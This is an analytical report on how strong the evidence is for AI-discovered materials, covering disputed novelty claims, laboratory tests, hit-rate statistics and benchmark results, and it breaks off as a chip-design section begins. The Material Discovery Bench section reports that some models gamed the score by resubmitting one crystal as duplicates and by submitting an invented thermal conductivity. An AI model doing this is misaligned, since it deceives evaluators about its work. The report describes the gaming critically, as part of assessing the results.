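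Some of the gap may also come from where AI companies have directed their effort. Open mathematical problems are a convenient test of a new model, because a company can test it on 4,000 theorems in a few weeks without hiring technicians. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, complained in an open letter about companies using the problems this way. Nobody knows what an equally large effort, with enough laboratories to support it, would achieve in materials science.

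Success in mathematics also requires only a proof, whereas a new material has to be useful and affordable. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of the ideas to have practical value once people understood them.

The nearest physical equivalent of a proof is a physical sample whose measured performance matches the model's prediction. A fairer comparison would count how many such samples AI projects produced over the same months and how many failed attempts each one took. The number of failures per success matters most for the forecasts, because a fall would mean that AI was reducing the need for physical tests. If successes rose only because projects tested more candidates, that would suggest that physical testing was still the bottleneck.

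## New materials: how novelty is tested

Counting AI-designed samples requires deciding which are new, and some of the best-known claims in materials science have been disputed on this point.

### New formulas, new structures and new uses

A material can be new in its formula, its structure or its use. Potassium chloride has the same arrangement of atoms as table salt, with potassium in place of sodium, so a chemist who had seen only table salt would count it as a new formula in a known structure. A new structure type is an arrangement that no known compound has. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that chemists established most structure types decades ago and rarely find another. New formulas are much easier to propose, because replacing one element with a similar one in a known structure often gives a plausible compound.

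A known compound can also turn out to have an unnoticed use. Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, merged 55 databases into a list of 14.6 million crystals and trained models to predict the missing properties. They found 580 crystals that chemists had already made and that looked promising for an application, although no database recorded the relevant property. One was a rhenium nitride, ReN₂, with a predicted bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 349 gigapascals. Researchers had already measured 428 gigapascals, so the property was real but missing from the databases. For some others, such as W₂OsB₂, Song and colleagues found no measurement anywhere.

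A new crystal is not always better than a known one. Song and colleagues compared the top 100 crystals from MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model, with the top 100 from a search of existing records, checking each for a bulk modulus of at least 250 gigapascals. In DFT calculations, all 98 generated crystals they could evaluate met this threshold, compared with 55 of 94 from the search. But the crystal with the highest bulk modulus came from the search, at 440 gigapascals compared with 401 for the best generated crystal, and every generated crystal that passed contained osmium, one of the rarest metals.

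### Searching, matching and measuring distance

The simplest check is to look up the formula in a database, but this can miss known compounds. The main record of crystals that people have made is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which needs a licence, while free databases such as the Materials Project consist largely of calculations. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted compounds after removing those that the databases marked as known. A later literature search found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

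Structure matching compares the atoms' positions as well as the formula. The software tests whether the repeating unit of one crystal fits over that of another, and returns yes or no. The usual tolerances, given in *CrystalGRW* (2025), which presents another generative model, allow the edges of the two units to differ by 20%, their angles to differ by 5 degrees, and atoms to be out of place by up to 0.3 of the typical spacing between them. With tighter tolerances, more crystals count as new.

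Geometric distance measures how much two crystals differ, rather than giving a yes or no on whether they match. Zhang and colleagues use a measure called PDA (pointwise deviation from asymptotic). A program lists the distances from each atom to its neighbours, pairs up the atoms of the two crystals as closely as possible, and reports the largest remaining difference. If that difference is 0.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), at least one atom has to move by 0.05 ångströms or more before the crystals coincide. A desktop computer can prepare about 170,000 ICSD structures for such a search in 35 minutes. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) warns that novelty scores depend on the choice of measure.

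None of these checks shows whether a generative model did anything a simpler method could not. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) proposes a direct test. Researchers take similar crystals from the model's training data, swap in the elements of the generated crystal, and computationally adjust the positions of the atoms. If this produces the generated crystal, the older method of substitution would have been enough.

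The choice of database can matter more than the choice of method. When Song and colleagues compared nine sets of proposed crystals with the Materials Project alone, using a strict structural match, at least 97.9% of every set appeared to be new. One of those sets came from a program that enumerated combinations at random, so the test could not distinguish the AI models from random enumeration. When they compared only formulas, against all 55 databases, the formula was new for 34% of MatterGen's crystals, 16.7% of the random ones and 0.2% of those from CrystaLLM, a language model that writes descriptions of crystals. CrystaLLM would have scored 88% if its formulas had been compared with the Materials Project alone. However, about 98% of the crystals in the merged list are computed, so a match often means only that somebody else had already proposed the crystal.

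Many of the mistaken claims result from disorder. A DFT calculation requires a specific element at each site, so computed databases contain ordered crystals, in which two metals might alternate in a fixed pattern. In many real compounds, the metals share the same sites at random. The ordered version of such a compound may exist only on a computer, where it looks like a new material. Chemists can tell the two apart by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered by the sample form a series of peaks that depend on where the atoms are, and an ordered pattern adds extra peaks, which can be faint.

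### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

The largest claim of new materials comes from Google DeepMind's GNoME. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated candidates mainly by replacing elements in known crystals. Neural networks selected the candidates likely to be stable, density functional theory (DFT) was used to calculate their energies, and the results were used to train the networks for the next round. Six rounds produced 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases. But a structure's stability also depends on the other new structures, because it may be predicted to decompose into them. When Merchant and colleagues recalculated the convex hull, the set of structures not predicted to decompose into others, only 381,000 of the new structures remained on it.

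In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri questioned whether the materials on the list were new or useful. They found that many entries were known structure types with some elements swapped. Merchant and colleagues had reported more than 45,500 new prototypes (basic arrangements of atoms), compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, and argued that full substitution of elements could not have produced them.

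Song and colleagues' audit partly supports each side. It found that 91% of GNoME's crystals have new formulas, but only 45% had no match on the loosest test. That test looks for a known crystal with the same symmetry and the same proportions of elements, even if the elements differ. Crystals that match can still have different structures, so at most 55% repeat a known arrangement. The 91% figure also needs some caution, because most of GNoME's crystals contain four or five elements. Databases cover such combinations thinly, so a missing formula is weaker evidence that nobody has reported it.

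Merchant and colleagues also pointed out that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify crystals that exist. But the 736 crystals don't count as new materials from AI, because the other researchers made them without GNoME's help.

### The A-Lab correction

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its team reported in 2023 that the robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software chose the recipes and identified the products from their diffraction patterns.

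Leeman and colleagues re-analysed those patterns in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to a summary by Di Gianluca and colleagues, Leeman's group argued that about two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the original team had mistaken for new ordered ones, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

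Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in 2026 with a formal *Author Correction*, which explained that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They withdrew one compound because it had been in the training data. After examining the other 40 patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the score is now 36 of 57. In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials".

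The team no longer claims novelty, so that question is settled. Researchers still partly disagree about what the robots made, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. Song and colleagues' figures help explain the original claim. When they compared the 58 targets with ordered crystals in experimental databases, 57 had formulas that seemed new. Including disordered entries cut this to 36. Even those 36 may include new proportions of a familiar mixture, which many chemists would not call a new material.

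### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen's developers tried to guard against this problem. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) checked each generated crystal against about 968,000 others, including 117,652 disordered ones from the ICSD, using a matcher designed to allow for disorder. By this test, 61% of the generated crystals were new. They then made one of the crystals, TaCr₂O₆. The sample turned out to be disordered, and its bulk modulus was within 20% of their target.

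Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, traced the compound to a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. The two structures look different on paper but coincide when one is rotated by 90 degrees, and the dimensions of their repeating units differ by at most 0.6%. Zeni and colleagues aimed for two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, while the old compound has equal numbers of each. Juelsholt's new fit to their diffraction data gave 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the old compound than to the target.

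The two fits differ because the original one assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible. In such a fit, a wrong value for composition can offset a wrong value for vibration. Juelsholt's figure is also uncertain, because it relies on a correction for an instrument whose details Zeni and colleagues had not described. But the structure matches the old one whatever the exact proportions.

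Juelsholt's title says that MatterGen predicted a compound from its training data. Zeni and colleagues describe the disordered ICSD crystals as part of the reference set for testing novelty, not the training set, though Juelsholt found three ordered versions of the compound in the training data. The novelty check therefore failed even though the right record was in the reference set.

Some chemists would still accept a new ratio of tantalum to chromium as a new material. Juelsholt proposes that a new ratio in a known mixture should count if nobody has explored that part of the range, or if the exact proportions improve a property. The MatterGen sample meets neither condition. Chemists had already mapped these oxides, and the sample's bulk modulus, the property for which Zeni and colleagues designed it, is 169 gigapascals, against 181 for the 1971 compound.

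Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. Zeni and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that disorder was a difficulty, and had identified some of MatterGen's iron oxides as probable cases. Apart from those oxides, Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen crystal with an earlier record, so this one example does not show that the rest were already known.

Corrections spread slowly. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a review published in the same month as Juelsholt's article, still gives A-Lab's total as 41 and describes TaCr₂O₆ as the first new material discovered with generative AI.

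### The Princeton test

These disputes are about whether AI's proposals were new. Chemists at Princeton University and their collaborators instead started with a new structure type they had found in the laboratory and tested whether AI models could arrive at it.

Zhang and colleagues dissolved gadolinium and nickel in a large excess of molten tin and cooled the mixture slowly, by one degree an hour for the last 400 degrees. Crystals of GdNiSn₄ grew in the liquid. X-ray diffraction showed alternating layers of GdSn₂ and NiSn₂, both of which chemists knew from other compounds. The layers combine in a new way, with each GdSn₂ layer shifted sideways relative to the one below it. Each NiSn₂ layer has a sheet in the middle where the tin atoms form pairs, as they do in related compounds. LuNiSn₄, with lutetium in place of gadolinium, has the same structure.

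They checked that the structure was new by searching the ICSD and the Materials Project for the closest entries by PDA distance. Two known crystals had the same symmetry and the same pattern of occupied sites, but they were 0.75 and 1.02 ångströms away, so the resemblance was superficial. The nearest entry, 0.036 ångströms away, was LuNiSn₄ itself, listed with a different structure that turned out to be wrong.

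That structure came from a paper published in 2000, which treated the paired tin atoms as a regular square grid. The paper's warning signs included tin atoms as little as 1 ångström apart, which is impossibly close, and sites that seemed only half full. The structure still entered the databases, and the Materials Project now lists six compounds of this family with it. The project's calculations let the atoms move towards their lowest energy but preserve the symmetry of the starting structure, which probably explains why its version of LuNiSn₄ is closer to the true structure than the ICSD's but still wrong. A program that excluded everything within, say, 0.05 ångströms of a known crystal would have rejected the new structure type as a duplicate of the incorrect one.

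Zhang and colleagues then tested the generative models MatterGen and DiffCSP++. The new structure has 48 atoms in its standard repeating unit, too many for the usual training sets, which stop at 20. They therefore used versions of both models trained on a set that allows up to 52. This set did not include GdNiSn₄, and it included LuNiSn₄ only once, in the wrong structure, among the examples held back to monitor training.

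MatterGen received only the formula, while DiffCSP++ also received the symmetry and the exact pattern of sites that the atoms occupy, one of 465,335 possible patterns. Each model generated 10,000 structures for each compound. The looser columns in the table include any matches from the stricter ones.

| Model | Compound | Matches at usual tolerance | Loose matches | Very loose matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
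| MatterGen | GdNiSn₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MatterGen | LuNiSn₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffCSP++ | GdNiSn₄ | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| DiffCSP++ | LuNiSn₄ | 0 | 13 | 18 |

The models did no better with LuNiSn₄, which is not magnetic, than with GdNiSn₄, so the failure cannot be explained by gadolinium's magnetism, which makes its compounds hard to calculate. DFT would not reject the structure as unstable either, since it puts GdNiSn₄ on the hull and LuNiSn₄ only 0.003 electronvolts per atom above it.

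The usual matching tolerance was also so loose that the wrong LuNiSn₄ structure in the training collection counts as a match for the correct one. A single match would therefore not have proved that a model had found the right structure, but none of the 40,000 generated structures matched even at this tolerance.

The test has limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues point out. If a model produced the structure once in every 5,000 attempts on average, a run of 10,000 would still miss it about 14% of the time. By comparison, Zeni and colleagues generated 10 million structures in one of their trials. Zhang and colleagues also compared the raw output without first adjusting the atoms' positions by calculation, a step that might have turned some of DiffCSP++'s loose matches into proper ones. Their version of MatterGen was trained on about 27,000 structures, compared with more than 600,000 for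 the published version. The test also covers only one family of compounds, chosen by a group that includes two of the chemists who had re-analysed A-Lab's data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model could have derived the structure if it had reasoned as chemists do about which layers fit together. The corrugated GdSn₂ layer relieves the crowding that otherwise makes this form of NiSn₂ stable only under high pressure. The explanation is good, but they worked it out after diffraction had revealed the structure. No chemist or model had predicted GdNiSn₄, so the test shows a weakness in two AI models but doesn't show that chemists would have done better. It also did not include the language-model agents of 2026, which might be able to reason this way.

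### What a credible claim includes

A claim of novelty should specify whether the formula, the structure or the use is new. GNoME's list would have caused less argument if the headline had described its entries as new formulas.

To judge whether computed crystals are new, readers need to know which databases the researchers searched, when, and with what tolerance, and whether the search covered disordered crystals. The researchers should also run the same check on randomly enumerated crystals. If 98% of those also count as new, a model's score of 98% does not show that it finds new crystals better than random enumeration does.

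Researchers who make a physical sample should also measure the proportions of its elements independently of the diffraction fit, and test whether an ordered or a disordered structure fits the data better. They should search the literature as well as the databases, name the closest known compound, and explain how theirs differs. They should also publish their raw data, since Juelsholt could correct the MatterGen result only because Zeni and colleagues had released theirs.

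Di Gianluca and colleagues counted a predicted compound as a success only if its predicted ordered structure formed and they could find no earlier report of the compound. GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si met this strict standard, and each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. All three came from databases of DFT calculations rather than from a generative model.

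## New materials: whether they can be made and perform

A new material can be impossible to make, or can lose its useful property at the temperature where people would use it. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations miss many of these failures because they usually describe a crystal at absolute zero.

### Order that heat destroys

A permanent magnet needs magnetic anisotropy, a built-in preference for one direction of magnetisation. Without it, a stray magnetic field could easily reverse the magnetisation. The strongest commercial magnets contain rare-earth elements such as neodymium, and researchers have long looked for a substitute made of more common metals. Antropov, Pradhan and Belashchenko (2026), in *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials*, searched Alexandria, a database of computed crystals, for rare-earth-free magnets with strong anisotropy and magnetisation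 that would stay magnetic above 600 kelvin. Twelve came close to meeting these criteria. All twelve had atoms in an ordered pattern, and none remained a candidate when the calculations allowed for disorder.

They used a predicted compound of iron, cobalt and boron, Fe₃CoB₂, to explain how this happens. At absolute zero its iron and cobalt atoms have the lowest energy in a regular pattern. Heat favours random arrangements, because there are far more of them, so the pattern is stable only below a certain temperature. A simple estimate of this order-disorder temperature is:

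T_od = 2 × (energy of random arrangement − energy of ordered arrangement) ÷ k_B

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 millielectronvolts per kelvin. The ordered arrangement is lower in energy by only about 5 millielectronvolts per magnetic atom, which gives a temperature of about 116 kelvin, or −157 °C. Another version of the calculation gave 174 kelvin.

The atoms also have to move into the pattern, and in a solid they move fast enough only above the Tammann temperature, roughly half to two thirds of the melting point. These alloys melt at around 1,500 kelvin, so their atoms need at least 750 kelvin. At that temperature the random arrangement is the stable one, and once the alloy is cool enough for the pattern to be stable, the atoms move too slowly to form it. Antropov and colleagues conclude that no heat treatment can produce the ordered compound, even though a DFT calculation at absolute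 zero favours it.

The estimate is rough, but the ordering energy would have to be more than four times as large to change the conclusion. The argument applies only to heat treatment. Depositing the atoms one layer at a time might still produce the pattern, but probably not at a price motor makers would pay.

Calculations at absolute zero can also rule out materials that chemists can make. AZoM's *Atomic Precision Helps Scientists Tailor Thin MXenes for Space Systems* reports that chemists at Argonne National Laboratory made 40 layered compounds known as MAX phases, with up to nine metals each. Computer models had predicted that those with seven or more metals would be unstable, but the randomness of the mixture stabilised them. Chemists remove layers from MAX phases to make MXenes, sheets a few atoms thick that usually consist of metal with carbon or nitrogen. Biby (2026), in *High-Fidelity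 In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, calculated the stability of 1,040 MXenes and found 115 that become stable only somewhere between 500 and 2,000 kelvin, so a search that kept only crystals on the hull at absolute zero would have discarded them.

### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, released *Material Discovery Bench* in August 2026 to test whether AI agents can both design a material and explain how to make it. The agents must find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Chip makers want to stack memory directly on top of logic to shorten the distance data travels, but the insulators in current chips trap too much heat.

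A candidate passes if simulations give it a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant (a measure of how much electrical energy an insulator stores) below 10, a Young's modulus (stiffness) of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6 gigapascals. It must also be dynamically stable, meaning that small movements of its atoms do not turn the crystal into a different structure. A crystal can be dynamically stable and still lie far above the hull. Diamond would pass all these tests easily, so a pass does not show that a new material is better than existing ones.

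All seven models found candidates that passed. Their runs used 30 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). Together, the models produced more than 500 materials that the company considers new. Each model also had to write a recipe for depositing its material as a thin film. The company published a breakdown of the recipe verdicts for four of the models.

| Model | Computed materials per run | Recipes critically flawed | Recipes possible to attempt but unlikely to work | Recipes worth attempting |
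|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | no breakdown | no breakdown | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | no breakdown | no breakdown | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | no breakdown | no breakdown | 0 |

The counts for Opus 5 and Fable 5 add up to slightly more than the company's totals of 222 and 160, but the difference is too small to matter. Only one recipe was worth attempting. The company was still trying to make that material when it published the results, and Fernholz's November 2026 report, *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, mentions no outcome. AI companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

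A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists in thin films, and the company says those specialists reviewed and calibrated the model's grading. Nobody has tried the rejected recipes, so the verdicts are still opinions. The leaderboard also has no human entry for comparison. If an experienced chemist could not write a workable recipe for these materials either, the problem would be the choice of materials rather than the recipes.

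Some models found ways to raise their scores without finding new materials. In one earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times, describing it with larger and larger repeating units. The novelty check compared only the units, so duplicates could inflate the count of discoveries. Opus 5 did the same ten times in one run. In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although its instructions asked for measured values only and said that the grader would recalculate them, which catches invented numbers.

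Discovered Materials also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Business Standard's *AI materials startup Discovered Materials raises $9 million seed round*, the company builds AI agents that find materials for chips, and it released the benchmark alongside news of its funding. It benefits if people believe that models can design hundreds of materials but that only a specialised company can make them. The poor recipe scores fit that interest, so an outside group should repeat the grading.

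In November the company offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems in materials science. Fernholz reports that the company first let leading models work on each problem for several days, with internet access, and that they made little headway. The problems are mostly about explaining known phenomena, so the models' failure to solve them is only indirect evidence about their ability to design products.

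### Recipes tested in the laboratory

Language models do much better with familiar chemistry. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes by chemists at Johns Hopkins University with recipes by a language model for Ruddlesden-Popper compounds, a well-studied family of layered metal oxides. Laboratory workers followed each recipe twice and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. For known compounds, 83% of the trials of human recipes succeeded in the first round, compared with 75% for the model's. For previously unreported compounds, 17% of the trials of human recipes succeeded, compared with 22% for the model's.

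The bar for success was low in both cases. An attempt to make a known compound counted as a success even if that compound was a minor part of the product. An attempt to make an unreported compound counted if diffraction showed any new substance, whether or not it was the target. The team described the structure of only one new compound in detail, Ba₃PtO₅, which formed by accident when one of the ingredients reacted with the platinum crucible specified in a chemist's recipe.

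The results probably differ from those of Material Discovery Bench because the targets differ. Chemists have published many recipes for oxides of this kind, and a model can adapt one by changing the metal, but a thin film of an unfamiliar crystal has no similar recipe to adapt. Recorded recipes are also often incomplete. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined two existing collections and found that more than 92% of the records in one and 98% in the other lacked essential details, such as the heating temperature or time.

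### A capacitor ceramic from 448 papers

A team at Seoul National University avoided the problem of finding a new recipe by searching among variations on ceramics that chemists already knew how to make. The team wanted a lead-free material for multilayer ceramic capacitors, the small components that store charge in phones and cars. The material needs a high dielectric constant, unlike the insulation in a stacked chip, and the constant must change little as the capacitor heats up.

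SciTechDaily's *AI Searched 150 Million Materials* describes the method. The team used language models to extract compositions and processing conditions from 448 papers and converted published graphs into numbers, producing 1,202 records. It trained 30 models on these records to predict three measures of dielectric constant and temperature stability, and prioritized compositions on which the models agreed. The search began with about 150 million virtual compositions. A first round of exclusions left about 940,000, according to Centrum.cz, and stricter conditions left 37. The team then took the family with the most candidates, refined its proportions and made two versions, one with 1% tin and one with 2%.

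The two materials had dielectric constants of 3,422 and 3,307 at room temperature. Both met the industry's X7R class, which requires the constant to stay within 15% of its 25 °C value from −55 °C to 125 °C. They therefore also met the less strict X5R and X6R classes, which have the same lower limit but stop at 85 °C and 105 °C. The measured curves closely followed the predicted ones, according to *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* (2026).

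These are real measurements of materials that the models helped choose, so the ceramics reach the grade of a working test. They have not yet been compared fairly. The team compared them with barium titanate, whose dielectric constant changes sharply at around 125 °C, but a new ceramic has to beat the X7R capacitors that manufacturers already sell, many of which are made with modified barium titanate. A buyer would also want to know how finished capacitors hold up under voltage over several years, and what they cost.

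The figure of 150 million is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the virtual compositions differ only slightly in their proportions. A finer grid would have produced a larger number without improving the search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning assisted composition design of high-entropy Pb-free relaxors with giant energy-storage*, used machine learning to choose another lead-free capacitor ceramic, which stored 20.7 joules per cubic centimetre at 86% efficiency in the laboratory.

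### MXenes from old records

The first report of MXenes appeared in 2011, but chemists had made some compounds with the same layered structure decades earlier and classified them under other names. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden used AI to look for such compounds.

In *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes*, Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary database search to find 541 compounds of suitable elements in the proportions 2:1:2. They trained a classifier on 1,050 labelled crystal structures, half of them MXenes, and it gave 270 of the 541 compounds a probability above 80% of being MXenes. The databases listed 33 of these 270 as already made, and the team found another 17 in the literature. Chemists already recognised 12 of these 50 compounds as MXenes. The other 38 had been overlooked, including a cerium compound first reported in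 1949.

Those figures come from an August 2026 preprint. The version that *Science* published on 29 October has 56 matching compounds, 33 of them previously overlooked, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial rescató del olvido 33 materiales* (2026). The count depends on how the team defines the family.

The old compounds led the team to try rare-earth metals. The team made 11 previously unreported MXenes, containing metals such as neodymium and gadolinium, and remade several known ones (five in the preprint, seven in *Science*). For the fluorine compounds, the team mixed the metal with PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans, and heated one spot for about five seconds. The reaction then supplied its own heat and finished within about five minutes. Four of the bromine compounds the team made lie 0.07 to 0.12 electronvolts per atom above the hull, so a strict stability filter would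 have rejected them.

The samples are still some way from a product. One yttrium compound was about 90% pure, but a thulium compound was only about 54% pure. In air, the thulium compound changed from green to light red and seemed to swell, although diffraction could still detect it after a month. Measurements of how some samples absorb light agreed well with calculations. Most of the magnetic behaviour that might make the materials useful has only been predicted, and the preprint contains no tests in a battery, filter or electronic device. Nakamura (2026), writing for WirelessWire News, adds that no one has yet shown that the materials can be made reliably in quantity.

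AI contributed modestly to this result. The classifier sorted 541 structures that a simple search had produced, which an expert could have done by hand in a few weeks. The choice of rare-earth carbides came partly from the classifier's scores, but the fast synthesis, which may matter more to industry, came from the chemists.

### How much a few successes prove

The Seoul result, two successes in two attempts, is compatible with any hit rate from about 16% to 100%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, both succeed with probability p². A standard 95% interval leaves out values of p that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time, and setting p² = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.158. For n successes in n attempts, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/n. Six out of six would raise it to 54%, and it would take 17 out of 17 to reach 80%.

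The lower limit of 16% is too high because the calculation assumes independent attempts. The two ceramics differ by one percentage point of tin, so if one worked, the other probably would too. Counting them as a single attempt gives a lower limit of 2.5%.

Three of the 34 predicted compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make met their strict standard, a hit rate of 9%, with an interval of about 2% to 24%. This interval overlaps with the one for the Seoul ceramics, and the tests were very different. The Florida team was testing whether a new compound would form at all, while the Seoul team was adjusting a ceramic that it had good reason to expect would form. The MXene project's hit rate is unknown because the preprint lists 17 compounds that the team made but not the number of failed attempts.

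A hit rate also needs to be compared with what chemists would achieve without the models. If chemists choosing from the same family might have succeeded 30% of the time, they would get two out of two about one time in eleven. The Johns Hopkins experiment included a human baseline, but it was too small to show whether the two sides' success rates differed. Its error margins imply about 18 first-round trials of unreported compounds on each side, so the difference between 17% and 22% is one successful trial. A study would need about 100 trials on each side to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 17% to 34%.

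### Right for the wrong reasons

Most models never get even two physical tests. Researchers usually test a model by having it predict a hidden part of a dataset, and it can do well without having learned any chemistry. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners.

If one laboratory specialises in very efficient solar cells and usually works with the same few ingredients, a model could learn to recognise that laboratory's recipes and predict high efficiency for all of them. Its predictions would be good for new examples from the same laboratories but might fail on a new kind of cell.

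Jablonka tested for this in five datasets. One model predicted each material's property directly from its chemistry. A second used the same chemistry to guess who had published the material, where and in which year, and a third predicted the property from those guesses alone. The third model identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the direct model. For the most heat-resistant tenth of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, its accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 92.3% for the direct model. The guesses were of some use for predicting two other properties, but useless for predicting the capacity of battery materials.

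The solar-cell result is weaker than it looks. If only a tenth of the cells are in the top group, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% is poor evidence that a model understands solar cells. Jablonka compared the models with random guesses that put a tenth of the cells in the top group, which are right only about 82% of the time. The near-tie may therefore mean that neither model was good at finding the best cells. Jablonka acknowledges that the effect shrinks or disappears on some other measures.

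Researchers can guard against such shortcuts by holding back all the data from certain laboratories, or from papers after a certain year, instead of random entries. Making and testing a new composition is a better check if it differs enough from the training data. The Seoul models learned from 448 papers and could have picked up habits of particular groups, but the two ceramics behaved as predicted when the team made them. This is good evidence that the models work for this family of ceramics, but little evidence of how they would do with an unrelated one.

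### The cases nearest to use

Companies have made much larger claims about speed. *Has AI Solved Materials Discovery?*, by the investment firm Pangaea Ventures, reports Eonix's claim that its work on battery electrolytes is 37 times faster and 16 times cheaper than traditional research. Faster research does not show that a better electrolyte exists. Dunia, which works on catalysts, aims to cut development from decades to under three years. Pangaea accepts that AI has made screening much faster, but argues that it has not shortened the path from discovery to sale.

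The table applies the grades of evidence from earlier to the results that have got as far as a laboratory.

| Result | Outside measurement | Scale | Customers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul capacitor ceramics | None reported | Laboratory samples | None reported | Working test |
| Linköping MXenes | None reported | Laboratory powders and pellets | None reported | Physical sample |
| Tungsten catalyst for splitting water, also from Seoul | None reported | Laboratory | None reported | Working test |
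| Discovered Materials' heat-conducting materials | None reported | Company laboratory | Research partners among chip companies | Physical sample, on the founder's word |
| Radical AI's alloys | None reported | More than 25 alloys a day | None reported | Physical sample |
| Additive for a drug-making reaction | Tests with a partner company | Laboratory reactions | None reported | Working test |

Discovered Materials seems closest to paying customers. Its co-founder Akash Ramdas told Business Standard in August that the company had taken three months to make thermal materials that match products large chemical companies took years to develop. If so, it has greatly sped up development. But a material that only matches existing products is not a practical advance unless it is cheaper or easier to use, and the company has not named the products its materials match. Its other founder, Advaith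 Sridhar, told Fernholz in November that he expected an industrially useful material within a year, which implies the company did not yet have one.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* reports that GPT-5.4, working with an AI system from the company Molecule.one, found an additive that improves the Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction chemists use to build drug molecules. The additive raised the yield for more than 80% of the starting materials tested. A chemist in another lab could check this within days by running the reaction with and without it. The additive may reach users sooner than a new material would, because it changes an existing process and needs no new factory. Its practical value depends on how much it raises the yield and what it costs.

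Radical AI, a New York company, has the equipment to settle some of the open questions about hit rates. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company's automated laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day. At that rate, the company could make and characterise 100 alloys chosen by its models and 100 chosen by metallurgists in about eight days, then publish how many of each met a target set in advance.

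## Chip design: choosing a fair comparison

Engineers can measure a chip design in software before a factory makes it, so comparing an AI design with a human one should be easier than comparing two alloys. But researchers have argued since 2021 over whether Google's AlphaChip tool lays out chips better than older methods do, and much of the argument is about what to compare it with.

### What "better" means for a chip

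Engineers usually judge a chip design by its power, performance and area, and their employers also care how long the design took to make. Power is the electricity the chip uses, performance depends largely on clock speed, and area determines how many chips fit on a silicon wafer. Improving one often worsens another. For example, larger logic gates can drive signals faster, but they take up more space and use more power.

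Before a chip is manufactured, engineers check its performance by estimating whether signals arrive on time. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (1 gigahertz) and the slowest signal needs 1,084. That signal is 84 picoseconds late, a figure known as the worst negative slack. Engineers must either shorten its path or slow the clock to about 922 megahertz. Total negative slack is the combined lateness of all late signals. The two measures can rank designs differently, because one design may have a single very late signal and another may have thousands that are slightly late.

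### How AlphaChip places components

A block of a chip can contain millions of small logic gates and hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memories. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) positioned the macros using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher.

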